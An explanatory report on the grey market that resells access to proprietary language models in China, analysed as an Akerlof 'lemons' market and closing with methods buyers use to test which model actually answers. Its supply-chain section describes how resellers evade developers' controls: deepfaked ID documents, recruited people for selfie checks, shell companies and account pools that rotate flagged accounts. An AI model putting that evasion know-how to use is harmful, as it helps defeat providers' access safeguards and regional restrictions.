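# Resold access to language models as a market for lemons

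## How access to language models is resold

A large language model is a program that continues text, and the strongest ones run only on servers that their developers control. Customers of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google send text to GPT-5, Claude or Gemini over the internet, get text back, and pay by the amount of text, without ever receiving a copy of the model. Intermediaries obtain access in one place and sell it in another, and much of this trade is unauthorised. Most of the evidence about it concerns China, where neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers service.

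### What the buyer sees

A program sends prompts to a model and receives answers through a web address called an endpoint. Developers charge by the token, the unit in which a model reads and writes text, often a short word or a piece of a longer one. The list price is the developer's published charge per million tokens, usually with a higher rate for the text the model writes than for the text the customer sends. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 6 December 2025 the list prices for GPT-5 were $1.25 for input tokens and $10 for output tokens, compared with $0.15 and $0.60 for the much smaller GPT-4o-mini. At those prices, a request with 2,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens cost 1.25 cents on GPT-5 and 0.09 cents on GPT-4o-mini, about a fourteenth as much.

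The customer chooses a model by writing its name in the request. OpenAI handles requests to its own endpoint and owns the models it serves, whereas an intermediary may or may not supply the model the customer named. The answer comes back as text labeled with a model name, and the intermediary's software can write that label too. Zhang and colleagues write that the seller observes its own routing choices while users observe "only a model name and price".

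### Four channels

The official endpoints for a proprietary model are the developer's own and those that cloud companies run with the developer's authorisation, as Microsoft does with Azure OpenAI. Routing platforms such as OpenRouter offer many models through a single address and disclose which upstream service handles the requests. A shadow API also sells access to a named proprietary model, but it uses its own credentials, sells in regions the developer does not serve, and does not document where the answers come from.

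Zhang and colleagues, who work mainly at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, turned that last description into a rule. A service counts as a shadow API only if it gives indirect access to frontier proprietary models, gets round the developer's regional controls, sells on credentials or credits that the intermediary issues, and publishes no account of its upstream route. The condition on credentials excludes a company that puts its own developer key behind its own server. The condition on the route excludes OpenRouter. Their fuller comparison runs to seven criteria:

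| Criterion | Documented channel | Shadow API |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream route | Publicly documented | Not documented |
| Credentials used upstream | The user's own key | The intermediary's key |
| Legal entity | A corporation that outsiders can verify | Typically an individual |
| Registration number | In a business or website registry | Rarely disclosed |
| Legal documents | Terms, service agreement, privacy policy | Often absent |
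| Regions | Authorised regions only | Bypasses restrictions |
| Payment | Corporate invoicing | Often a personal Alipay or WeChat account |

The researchers classified services as shadow APIs by their paperwork and routing, not by their answers, so a shadow API may or may not supply the advertised model. A shadow API supplies genuine access if it passes every request to the named model with the promised settings. Any seller of genuine access is a premium provider, whatever it charges. A seller that answers with a different model practises substitution.

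杨 (2026), in *热点回应丨如何甄别靠谱的“AI中转站*, an article in China's Science and Technology Daily, reports a slightly different classification by Ji Yan, a model specialist at China Mobile's cloud division. Ji's three classes are licensed cloud platforms, companies that buy official quota in bulk and redistribute it, and grey-market operators who split up shared accounts or reverse-engineer web interfaces. Ji's employer runs one of the platforms in the top class, so Ji has an interest in the ranking. A bulk buyer can be registered, issue invoices and sell exactly what it advertises, but still lack permission to resell American models, because official terms of service forbid customers to resell or redistribute their keys.

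### The supply chain

Chinese developers call a service that sells grey-market access to customers a transfer station (中转站), while English-language writers mostly call it a relay. Relays depend on a chain of suppliers. Matt Lenhard (2026) describes four layers in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*. He first encountered the trade as an engineer on an AI gateway that fraudsters kept abusing, and later found a Chinese forum where relay operators compare methods.

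Card and account merchants are at the top of the resale chain. Opening an Anthropic account takes a foreign phone number, an overseas credit card and a matching billing address. To meet these requirements, the merchants sell virtual cards built for American and European billing systems, and accounts registered in bulk. Others rent out phone numbers for text-message verification. In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, writing in the newsletter ChinaTalk that year, describes two ways around this check: forged documents with deepfaked faces, and agents who travel to lower-income countries to recruit real people to complete it. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) reports that some resellers set up shell companies in Southeast Asia, the Middle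 East and the United States, which then sign enterprise agreements with Anthropic or Amazon Web Services.

Account pools buy from the merchants. A pool gathers dozens or hundreds of accounts, tracks their login credentials and usage limits, switches to another account when a developer flags one, and offers them all through a single endpoint. A pool can include accounts on consumer coding tools built on the models, such as Kiro, because these tools can also be made to return answers.

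The relay sells access to the pool through a Chinese-language site, with a billing system and a customer-support group on WeChat. It competes with other relays on price. Its customers are developers, companies and smaller resellers who buy wholesale and repackage access for individuals on the shopping site Taobao.

The layers overlap, and Lenhard finds that many operators run both a pool and a relay. But almost no one runs the full chain. Qian attributes the market's resilience to this, because when a developer suspends one operator, the account suppliers and customers remain, and a replacement soon appears.

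The division of labour also limits what the seller knows. One service that Zhang and colleagues audited, which they call shadow API E, drew on more than 54 upstream providers and labelled the origin of some as undisclosed. It marked other offers as distilled, unstable or reduced in capability. Another service, run by a laboratory at a prestigious Chinese university, listed the source of some of its models as unknown. Such a relay knows more than its customer, but only about its immediate suppliers, so it may be passing on a substitution that somebody else made.

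### Gateway software and the multiplier

Relay operators do little engineering of their own. Almost every relay Lenhard examined ran one of two open-source programs, one-api or its offshoot new-api, with one-api about four times as common. Of the 17 shadow APIs that Zhang and colleagues identified, 11 ran on open-source systems, mainly these two. Many companies also use these programs to share their own accounts among staff, with a spending limit for each team.

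The operator installs the program and adds "channels", each consisting of a provider and a stock of keys. The program offers one endpoint in the same format as OpenAI's, so a customer's existing software keeps working after changing only the web address. For each request, the program takes a key from the stock, forwards the prompt to the provider, returns the answer, and deducts a charge from the customer's prepaid balance.

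That charge depends on the multiplier (倍率), the figure by which a relay scales the price of usage. If a request uses *a* tokens in and *b* tokens out, at list prices *p* and *q* per million, then with a multiplier *m* set against the list price the deduction is

charge = *m* × (*a* × *p* + *b* × *q*) ÷ 1,000,000.

At a multiplier of 1, the customer's balance falls by the list price. Zhang and colleagues calculated the equivalent ratios for GPT-5 at three shadow APIs and got 0.71, 1.00 and 1.09. The request that cost 1.25 cents at OpenAI therefore cost between 0.89 and 1.36 cents at these APIs.

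The price depends on both the multiplier and the number of yuan the relay charges for each dollar of balance, which is denominated in dollars of official usage. A relay with a multiplier of 0.5 that charges two yuan for each dollar of balance costs the same as one with a multiplier of 1 that charges one yuan. Even specialists get the units wrong. Lenhard cites a package of $3,333 in Anthropic credit for 425 yuan and describes it as 13 cents of usage per dollar spent. The package actually costs 0.13 yuan for each dollar of usage, far less than Lenhard's figure implies. A careful buyer can use this arithmetic to compare relays' prices precisely, but still has to rely on the relay for the token count and the identity of the model.

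### Who buys, and why

Regional bans are the main source of demand. OpenAI's endpoint is not directly reachable from China, Russia or Iran, and since 5 September 2025 Anthropic has also refused service to any entity majority-owned by companies headquartered in unsupported regions, wherever it operates. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) attributes the exclusion of Chinese users to the American government. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Ibrahim Dagher, Kevin Xiao and Tal Feldman, 2026) attributes it to the companies, an explanation that fits the terms of service better. Chinese developers want American models mostly for writing code, a task for which they still rate them above domestic models.

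Payment is another barrier. A developer in Beijing who gets past the block with a VPN still needs a foreign card, whereas a relay accepts yuan through WeChat or Alipay. Chainalysis surveyed 100 such services and found that 40% also accepted cryptocurrency, mostly stablecoins (tokens pegged to an ordinary currency).

Resellers also attract customers with low prices. Qian reports that relays were offering Claude at as little as a tenth of list price in 2026, and the security firm SOCRadar sees start-ups and research groups outside the blocked countries turning to discount resellers too. But low prices can't be the only attraction, because one of the three shadow APIs that Zhang and colleagues audited charged 9% more than OpenAI for every GPT model tested, and another charged exactly OpenAI's price. Customers who knew the list price and still paid that much wanted access, or a more convenient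 way to pay for it.

According to Qian, buyers include professors, students, tech workers and hobbyists, as well as companies that route internal work through a relay or build it into their own products. Some larger customers practise distillation, which means training their own models on a stronger model's answers.

Resold access is easiest to trace among researchers, because they publish their code. Zhang and colleagues checked the papers accepted at the 2024 ICLR and ACL conferences and found 92 projects with public code that called a language model through an endpoint. Close to a quarter of these, 21 projects, used at least one shadow API. They then searched for the same addresses elsewhere and identified 187 papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Most of the papers' authors worked in places with restricted access, such as China.

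Few of these buyers had anywhere to complain. Individuals who disclosed no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and four of the 17 had shut down before the researchers wrote up their results. Chinese law requires AI services to register and pass a security assessment. Most relays skip these steps, and those that stay small usually go unpunished. In June 2026 China's Ministry of State Security warned that some relays leak or trade user data, but acknowledged that the market also has legitimate operators (The Star, *Leaks and backdoors*, 2026).

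### The size of the market

Nobody has a reliable count of sellers. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*, published in October 2026, cites an occupant of an office building in Beijing's Haidian district who said that six of its roughly 30 tenants sell access to Claude and other American models. IANS, working from a South Korean newspaper's summary of that reporting, puts the national total at tens of thousands of resellers. A column in ZDNet Korea, 안 (2026), in *[안광섭 AI 진테제] 중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매*, gives The Information's estimate as thousands to tens of thousands, which is the safer range to quote.

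Counts of servers are firmer, although news reports give two very different numbers. Both come from the security firm Team Cymru, whose researchers confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data and later raised their total to more than 80,000. *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026), a report for Help Net Security, gives the larger figure in its headline and 10,800 in its summary line. *Network of 10,000 AI servers masks Chinese malicious activity* (Cimpanu, 2026) covered the same research on the same day using the earlier figure. The current number is 80,000, but the published detail describes the first batch, which was spread across 457 hosting networks, none with more than about 11% of the relays.

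Both numbers count servers, and one business can run many, so the 80,000 servers could belong to far fewer sellers. The scan may also have missed much of the trade. All but 58 of the first 10,867 relays ran sub2api or its predecessor, Claude Relay Service, which pool accounts and let customers call flat-rate subscriptions as they would an official endpoint. One-api and new-api, which Lenhard found behind almost every relay he looked at, hardly appear in the scan. Team Cymru may have found mostly the servers that pool accounts and Lenhard mostly the sites that sell to customers, or the scan may have recognised only certain software.

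The relays carry heavy traffic. Markovic reports that more than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong uploaded about 14 terabytes through one cluster of 304 relays hosted in the United States over eight days in late August.

### The question

The resale market is large and easy to enter, with many sellers, and buyers can compare prices closely but can hardly inspect the goods. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to describe what might happen in such a market. Buyers who cannot tell a sound car from a bad one, a "lemon", will pay only an average price for either. Owners of sound cars then keep them off the market, and the average quality of the cars for sale falls. Zhang and colleagues cite Akerlof's paper and see the same asymmetry of information in shadow APIs. The asymmetry alone does not establish that hiding a model's identity drives premium providers out of the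 resale market and leaves it to those who substitute other models. That also depends on what sellers pay for the goods and what buyers come to believe about them.

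## Akerlof's argument, restated for model access

In the main example of *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), nobody buys a used car, even though every car is worth more to the buyers than to its owner. Akerlof derives this result algebraically. The same algebra works for model access, but one of its assumptions fits a reseller much less well than it fits a car owner.

### The used-car example

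One group of people owns all *N* cars, whose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, with an average of 1. An owner values a car of quality *x* at *x* and will sell it for that much or more. A second group owns no cars and values the same car at 3/2 × *x*. If everyone could see each car's quality and the buyers had enough money, every car would be sold, and the two groups together would be better off by *N*/2.

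Now suppose that only the owners can see quality, and that cars sell at some price *p*. Owners whose cars are worth more than *p* to them keep them. The cars for sale therefore have qualities between 0 and *p*, with an average of *p*/2. A buyer values the average car on offer at

3/2 × *p*/2 = 3*p*/4,

which is less than *p*. This holds at every price, so no trade takes place.

At a price of 1, for example, only cars of quality 1 or less come to market. Their average quality is 0.5, and buyers value them at 0.75 on average. If the price drops to 0.75, the owners of cars between 0.75 and 1 withdraw, and the remaining cars are worth an average of 0.56 to buyers. Each price cut removes the best remaining cars, which lowers the average value to buyers and leads to another cut. This happens only because the better cars leave first. If owners of good and bad cars withdrew at the same rate, average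 quality would stay the same and the price could settle.

Akerlof puts the loss at half a unit per car. Nobody in the example gets cheated, because nobody trades. The loss comes entirely from missed sales that would have benefited both sides, and Akerlof argues that any account of the cost of dishonesty should include these missed sales.

### What the argument requires

The example rests on five premises.

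1. Sellers know the quality of what they sell. Akerlof adds that if owners and buyers have the same estimate of each car's quality, trade goes ahead almost as it would with full information. A relay that does not know what its account pool supplies may be no better informed than its customers. The pool is then the informed seller, and the relay is one of the buyers who may be getting lemons.
2. Buyers cannot tell good units from bad before they pay. A motorist usually finds out after some driving. A customer for model access may not, since a cheap model answers many questions as well as an expensive one.
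3. Good and bad units sell at a single price, the pooled price. This applies only where buyers really cannot distinguish the offers. Shadow API E marked some of its offers as distilled, and buyers can value an openly labelled offer on its own terms.
4. A good unit costs more to supply than a bad one. For a car owner the cost is the use of the car. For a reseller it is mostly what the upstream supplier charges. If good and bad units cost the same, honest sellers would have no special reason to leave.
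5. Nothing makes up for the missing information. Akerlof expected that something often would, and listed guarantees, brand names, chains and licences among the institutions that grow up in response.

### Two grades of access

Unlike Akerlof's cars, resold access comes mainly in two grades, the named model or something cheaper. *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for the Nobel prize that Akerlof shared that year, uses a two-grade version of the argument that suits this case well.

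All values and costs in this example are multiples of the developer's list price for a request. A buyer values an answer from the genuine model at 1.0 and an answer from the substitute at 0.2. A reseller pays 0.6 to supply the genuine answer and 0.05 to supply the substitute. These figures are illustrative, not estimates. The cost of 0.6 is possible only if resellers can get access below list price, as they must to sell it at a discount.

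Let *q* be the share of resold requests that the genuine model answers. A buyer who knows *q*, but cannot tell one seller from another, will pay up to

1.0 × *q* + 0.2 × (1 − *q*) = 0.2 + 0.8*q*.

If buyers compete for access, this is also the pooled price. Genuine sellers cover their costs only if 0.2 + 0.8*q* is at least 0.6, so *q* must be at least 0.5. If buyers keep some of the gain, the price is lower and the required share is higher.

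Above that threshold, the two kinds of seller can coexist. With 60 genuine sellers and 40 substituters, all the same size, the price is 0.68. A genuine seller earns 0.08 on each request and a substituter earns 0.63.

Below the threshold the market unravels. Suppose there are 45 genuine sellers and 55 substituters, and that the genuine sellers give up gradually:

| Genuine sellers | Substituters | Genuine share | Pooled price | Genuine seller's margin |
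|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 55 | 0.45 | 0.56 | −0.04 |
| 35 | 55 | 0.39 | 0.51 | −0.09 |
| 25 | 55 | 0.31 | 0.45 | −0.15 |
| 15 | 55 | 0.21 | 0.37 | −0.23 |
| 5 | 55 | 0.08 | 0.27 | −0.33 |
| 0 | 55 | 0 | 0.20 | none left |

A genuine seller initially loses only 0.04 per request and might reasonably wait for the price to recover. But each departure lowers the price for the sellers who remain, and by the time 30 have left, the loss per request is almost six times as large.

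Unlike the market in the car example, this one doesn't disappear. The substitute is worth 0.2 to buyers and costs 0.05, so the 55 substituters go on selling it at a profit of 0.15. Buyers now expect the substitute and pay accordingly, so on average they are not deceived. But the trade in genuine access, which would have produced a gain of 0.4 per request, has ended. If each seller handles one request, the remaining 55 sellers generate total gains of 8.25, whereas the original 100 could have generated 26.25 under full information.

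### Exit or conversion

In Akerlof's example, the owner of a good car can either sell it or keep it, because the owner cannot turn it into a lemon between the advertisement and the sale, or at least has little reason to. A reseller of model access has a third option. The operator of a relay decides which upstream provider handles each request, and can send a request for GPT-5 to a cheaper model by changing a setting. A genuine seller who is losing money can therefore start substituting cheaper models instead of leaving the market.

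Economists use "moral hazard" for a seller's hidden choice of quality after the terms are set, and "adverse selection" for the case in which quality is fixed and the price determines who stays in the market. Akerlof's introduction touches on both. He observes that when buyers judge sellers by a market average, the returns to good quality go mostly to sellers as a group, so each seller has an incentive "to market poor quality merchandise". But his formal example deals only with cars whose quality is already fixed.

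Conversion changes the result a good deal. In the market with 60 genuine sellers, the genuine share is safely above one half, so no seller has a reason to leave under Akerlof's argument. But a genuine seller who switches to the substitute saves 0.55 on every request. The switch reduces the genuine share from 0.60 to 0.59 and the pooled price by 0.008, so the seller gains about 0.54 per request. The other 99 sellers also receive the lower price.

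Substituting saves a seller the same amount whatever the genuine share is, so sellers gain by doing it even when that share is above the 0.5 threshold. If all 100 sellers are genuine, the price is 1.0 and each earns 0.40 a request. If all of them substitute, the price is 0.20 and each earns 0.15. They would all prefer the first situation, but no seller can preserve it alone, since an honest seller in a market of substituters gets about 0.2 for something that costs 0.6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a comparison Akerlof makes in his conclusion.

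A seller can also switch to the substitute gradually. Suppose 40 of 100 sellers are genuine, so the price is 0.52 and each genuine seller loses 0.08 per request. Any one of them could break even by sending about 15% of requests to the substitute. If all 40 do this, the price falls again, and they break even only when each sends about 35% to the substitute, at a price of 0.41. All 40 remain in the market and still supply the named model for most requests. But they have no reason to stop at breaking even, because each further request sent to the substitute saves another 0.55.

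Only something outside this arithmetic can hold a seller back: honesty, fear of exposure, or the hope of repeat business. Some sellers may have enough of these to resist conversion. Akerlof's threshold matters again for them, because they will leave rather than cheat or sell at a loss. A market could well see both outcomes, with scrupulous sellers leaving and the rest converting.

For resold access, conversion seems a more natural outcome than exit because it is cheaper than closing a business, takes effect immediately and can be reversed. The two look much the same to a buyer, but they leave different traces and call for different remedies. A seller who left because honest trade was unprofitable may return once buyers can recognise honesty, but one who converted is still in the market and may convert again after passing a check.

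### Partial unravelling and multiple equilibria

Even where sellers cannot convert, Akerlof's total collapse is a special case. The lecture notes *Adverse Selection* (1999) give a milder example, in which car quality is spread evenly from 2,000 to 6,000 dollars and buyers value each car at 20% more than its owner does. At a price of 3,000 dollars, the cars on offer have an average quality of 2,500, so buyers value them at 3,000 on average, and only the worst quarter of all the cars is sold.

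The difference lies mainly in the worst car. If the lowest quality is *a*, and buyers value quality at *k* times the owner's figure (with *k* less than 2), trade reaches up to a price of

*p* = *ka* ÷ (2 − *k*),

as long as there are cars of that quality. With *a* = 2,000 and *k* = 1.2 this gives 3,000. In Akerlof's example *a* is zero, so *p* is zero too. A market whose worst goods have some value will keep trading in at least those goods.

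Differences between sellers' costs also produce partial unravelling. Suppose 60 resellers can supply genuine access at costs that rise in even steps from 0.31 to 0.90, perhaps because some have better upstream deals, while 20 others sell substitutes. Buyers' values stay as before. If buyers could recognise the genuine sellers, they would pay 1.0 and all 60 could trade profitably. Under a pooled price, the 15 with the highest costs leave, the other 45 stay, and the price settles at about 0.75. About 69% of the access still on sale is genuine.

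The same 80 people can also reach a much worse outcome. If buyers expect only substitutes, they offer 0.20. No genuine seller can supply at that price, so none enters and the buyers turn out to be right. This market has two stable equilibria, or states in which nobody has reason to change course. The threshold between them is about five genuine sellers. With five, the price is 0.36, which is enough to draw in a sixth and then others, but with four it is 0.33 and the fourth is already losing money.

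A market's outcome therefore depends on its history as well as its costs. If a scandal persuaded buyers that all relays cheat, a functioning market could fall into the bad equilibrium, and buyers' pessimism would keep it there after the original offenders had gone.

Economists disagree about how much weight to give the possibility of multiple equilibria. Replying to the economist Charles Wilson, Rose (1993), in *Equilibrium and Adverse Selection*, showed that there is only one equilibrium if quality follows certain standard statistical distributions. In a 1992 working paper with the same title, Rose called multiple equilibria the less plausible case. That may be right for cars, which come in every condition. But access that is either GPT-5 or a much smaller model has only two quality levels, and the example above shows that two are enough to produce multiple equilibria.

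Wilson's contribution, in *The Nature of Equilibrium in Markets with Adverse Selection* (1980), was to compare markets in which an auctioneer, buyers, or sellers set the price. Only the auctioneer necessarily produces a single price at which supply equals demand. When buyers or sellers set the price, several prices may coexist, and at some of them supply may exceed demand.

A buyer who could name a price might escape the bad equilibrium by offering 0.60, which would attract 30 genuine sellers along with the 20 substituters. The average offer would then be worth 0.68, more than the buyer pays. But relays post their own prices, and a small customer can mostly only accept or refuse them.

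A buyer who needs high quality may also prefer a higher pooled price. *Adverse Selection* illustrates Wilson's point with a buyer called Smith, who would pay 100,000 dollars for a car of quality 5,000 or more and nothing for any other. At the going price of 3,000, no such car is for sale. At 6,000, every owner is willing to sell and a quarter of the cars would suit Smith, so he prefers the higher price. The market ends up with two prices, and owners queue to sell at the upper one. A researcher whose results are worthless unless GPT-5 produced them is in a position rather like Smith's, and may sensibly pay more in the hope of reaching sellers who cannot afford to serve the cheap tier. Sellers who substitute another model will be just as keen to sell at the higher price, so paying it improves the researcher's odds of getting GPT-5 but does not guarantee it.

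### Buyers who can use an official endpoint

The buyers in Akerlof's example cannot get a car of guaranteed quality, although real car buyers can often go to a dealer who offers a guarantee. Some buyers of model access also have a safe alternative, since they can pay list price at the developer's endpoint. Others live where the developer offers no service, and a relay may be their only practical source.

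For a buyer who values genuine access at exactly the list price, the official endpoint makes no difference, since using it leaves nothing over. But consider one who values it at 1.5 and the substitute still at 0.2. Buying officially leaves this person 0.5 better off. A relay has to match that, so the most they will pay it is

(0.2 + 1.3*q*) − 0.5 = 1.3*q* − 0.3.

A genuine reseller with costs of 0.6 can serve such customers only if *q* is at least 0.69. If the same customers had no official access, they would pay up to 0.2 + 1.3*q*, and a share of 0.31 would be enough.

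Official access thus makes genuine sellers more likely to leave the resale market. It caps the resale price at 1 and forces resellers to offer a discount for risk. The customers who care most about getting the genuine model would need the largest discount, so they buy from the developer instead. Those who still buy from relays by choice are more often people for whom the substitute would do nearly as well, and genuine sellers earn little in a market that serves mainly them.

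Captive buyers have the opposite effect. At a genuine share of 0.7, someone who values the model at 1.5 and cannot buy it officially would pay up to 1.11. This may help explain how one of the audited shadow APIs could charge 9% more than OpenAI, even if its customers knew they might get a different model. By creating captive buyers, regional bans can therefore keep genuine resellers in business at levels of distrust that would drive them out elsewhere.

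Captive buyers don't weaken the case for conversion, because they raise the price for genuine and substituting sellers alike and leave the saving from substitution at 0.55. A high price may persuade an honest reseller to stay in the market, but it gives a dishonest one no reason to supply the named model.

### What two papers on language models assert and test

Two recent papers connect language models with Akerlof's argument, and neither tests whether good sellers leave.

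Zhang and colleagues are more cautious and claim only that information is asymmetric. Their measurements bear on some of the premises of Akerlof's argument. They tested the identity and performance of eight models at each of three services, or 24 endpoints, and found no reliable relationship between an endpoint's price relative to the official one and its loss of accuracy.

That is what one would expect if buyers cannot infer quality from price. The researchers say it "directly refutes" the idea that more expensive shadow APIs are more faithful, which seems too strong for 24 endpoints from three sellers. The standard error of their estimate is larger than the estimate, and loss of accuracy is only an indirect measure of whether the named model answered.

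The researchers saw four services close but do not attribute a cause to any of the closures. They measured fidelity at only three services, all of which stayed open throughout the study period, so the data cannot show whether the four that closed had been more honest than the survivors. It is also unclear whether the genuine share was rising or falling, because the study covers a single period of measurement, from September to December 2025.

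*LLM eBay* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes the bolder claim that the information gap leads buyers to undervalue good models, "forcing honest sellers to exit the market". The paper is about a proposed marketplace for fine-tuned checkpoints, which are copies of a model that someone has trained further on their own data. A buyer downloads a checkpoint and uses it as a starting point for more training. The seller may lie about the writing style the checkpoint has learned.

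A simulation of this marketplace had 50 sellers and 500 buyers, and 40% of the sellers misreported. When buyers relied on sellers' unverified claims, 96.3% of sellers still avoided a loss, which is how the paper defines participation. With verification but flat payments, the share was slightly lower, at 92.4%. If honest sellers were being forced out, it should have happened in the unverified market.

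The simulation could not have produced that unravelling, however. It has a single round, so nobody can leave after a bad one. In the unverified version, prices are fixed in advance at 1.15 times a seller's cost per sale and do not fall when buyers grow suspicious. Honest sellers also have no higher costs than dishonest ones. The paper takes the unravelling from Akerlof as a premise and tests a remedy for misreporting. A finished checkpoint has a fixed quality, like a car, and in that respect suits Akerlof's model better than resold access does.

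### Five predictions

If hidden quality is driving genuine sellers out of the resale market, five things should be observable. Conversion would also produce some of them, so it helps to know where the two explanations predict different things.

1. Exit should be selective by fidelity. Sellers who supply the named model should close, or drop that model, more often than sellers who substitute. Testing this requires someone to measure fidelity while the sellers are still open and then to see who leaves. Under pure conversion, closures would have no particular connection with earlier honesty.

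2. The genuine share should fall. This calls for repeated audits of the same market, preferably weighted by the number of requests each seller handles. Both accounts imply a decline, but conversion would show up within individual sellers, as endpoints that once passed a test begin to fail it, while exit would change the mix of sellers and leave each one as it was.

3. The pooled price should fall towards what the substitute is worth, from above 0.6 to 0.2 in the example. Again both accounts agree. A low price is weak evidence by itself, because resellers who find a cheaper source of the genuine model can also cut their prices. Captive buyers and separate price tiers could keep some prices high even as quality declines.

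4. Trade should shrink. When the 45 genuine sellers leave in the example, 45% of the requests go with them. Conversion leaves all 100 sellers in business, handling as many requests as before at a lower price. Since demand for the strongest models is growing anyway, a fair test would compare resellers' volumes with those at official endpoints, or with those at resellers whose route buyers can check.

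5. Genuine supply should recover once buyers can check which model answers. If sellers had left, recovery means new entrants or returning ones, and it may take time. If they had converted, the same sellers can switch back within a day. Something like the second happened on the auction site eBay after it changed its rating system in a way that made buyers' ratings of sellers less biased. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016), in *Market transparency, adverse selection, and moral hazard*, found that buyers became significantly more satisfied with sellers, but that sellers did not leave at a higher rate. Given the choice between leaving and behaving better, the sellers on eBay behaved better.

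## How far a buyer can verify which model answers

Akerlof's argument depends on buyers being unable to tell good units from bad. Buyers of model access are not quite so limited, because they can buy and test some answers for a few cents. What they learn depends on the task, the test method, and whether they can also get answers from an official endpoint.

### Search, experience and credence goods

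In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson classified goods by when the buyer learns their quality. A buyer can judge a search good, such as a dress, before paying, but has to use an experience good, such as tinned tuna, to judge it. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, which the buyer cannot judge even after use without paying for more information. For example, a patient whose appendix has been removed seldom knows whether it was diseased.

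Model access can be an experience good or a credence good, depending on the task. Someone who asks for a summary of an email can see whether the summary is useful, so usefulness is an experience quality. But a much cheaper model might have written an equally good summary, so the buyer can't tell from its quality which model wrote it. That makes the model's identity a credence quality.

For hard tasks with checkable answers, model access is closer to an experience good, though the buyer learns its quality slowly. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model whose fingerprint matched what one service offered as GPT-4o-mini. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 44.61% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.93%. On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, they scored 14.44% and 3.33% respectively, or about four and one of the 30 problems. A buyer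 with enough problems of that difficulty might notice the swap, but the genuine model also fails most of them, so a single wrong answer doesn't prove that the model was swapped.

If the buyer also cannot check the answer, as with many medical and legal questions, they must take both the model's identity and the quality of its work on trust. Darby and Karni's category of credence goods depends on the cost of checking, so a cheap and reliable identity test would move model access out of it.

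### Asking the model, and scoring its answers

The simplest check is to ask the model what it is. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) found that few models can name themselves correctly and that many give a wrong name, usually because their training data included another model's output. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini called itself GPT-4. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) reports that DeepSeek calls itself ChatGPT in 64% of fresh conversations. Sellers can also dictate the name in a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the customer's text. The check can therefore fail an honest relay or pass a dishonest one.

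A benchmark, a set of questions with known answers, tests something closer to what the buyer is paying for. The buyer runs it through the reseller and compares the score with the official one. This works when the substitute is much weaker, but it can miss smaller differences. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared several models with quantised copies, which store the model's numbers at lower precision to save memory and computing. Llama-3-70B scored 78.17% on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, and its quantised copy 77.84%. On GPQA, another benchmark, the copy scored higher, at 33.21% against 29.55%.

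Scores also vary with temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. A reseller that does not disclose its temperature can blame a poor score on the setting.

### Fingerprint tests

A fingerprint test checks a model's answers for traits that distinguish it from other models. Pasquini and colleagues built LLMmap, which uses eight questions they selected from a pool of about 50. A good question draws different answers from different models, but similar answers from the same model under different system prompts and temperatures. The types they considered include questions about the model's origin and training, harmful requests that most models refuse in characteristic wording, and sentences that mix several languages.

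The tool asks eight questions and converts each question and its answer into a list of numbers that represents their meaning and style. A small neural network combines the eight lists and picks the most likely of 42 known model versions. Its training used many simulated applications with different system prompts and settings, so that the network would learn to ignore these differences. The tool identified the right version more than 95% of the time.

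That figure applies only if the model is one of the 42. In a second mode, LLMmap produces a signature and looks for the nearest match in a database. Users can add models to the database without retraining the network. A buyer who has the database does not need an official endpoint, but whoever added the model must have had one or a copy of the model.

### Distribution tests

Models answer with some randomness, so two endpoints running the same model rarely return identical text. Cai and colleagues found that even with randomness turned off, answers from commercial services never exactly matched answers from the same model on the researchers' own hardware. A distribution test therefore compares many answers at once.

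Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used 25 prompts, each a fragment of a Wikipedia article for the model to continue, and took about ten continuations of each from both endpoints. To measure the similarity of two continuations, they lined them up and counted the positions at which the characters matched. The test statistic is

difference = (average similarity within the reference sample) + (average similarity within the reseller's sample) − 2 × (average similarity between the two samples).

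If both samples of answers come from the same distribution, the difference between them should be close to zero. To find out how large a difference chance alone could produce, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two samples many times and recalculate the difference each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a difference as large as the real one, the tester rejects the reseller's endpoint.

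The test caught every swap between unrelated models, but only about three quarters of swaps within the Llama family, such as Llama-3.1 8B for Llama-3.1 70B. Against subtler changes to a single model, including quantisation, its median detection rate was 77.4% when it compared tokens. The rate was lower when it compared characters, which are often all a buyer receives. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

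The test needs a trustworthy reference sample produced with the same settings, and it reacts to any difference between the samples, even a trivial one. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found that it always rejected one service's copy of Mistral, which left out the space at the start of each answer. When the researchers put the space back, the rejection rate fell to 21%.

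Zhu and colleagues presented their own method at the ICLR conference in 2026. It needs only one answer per prompt from the reseller. The tester runs a genuine copy of the model locally and generates 100 answers to the same prompt. The tester then scores every answer, including the reseller's, by how far down its tokens appear in the genuine model's list of likely next tokens. If the reseller's answer scores higher than 73 of the 100 local ones, its rank is 0.73. Over 100 prompts, an honest reseller's ranks should spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the test measures how far the actual ranks depart from an even spread.

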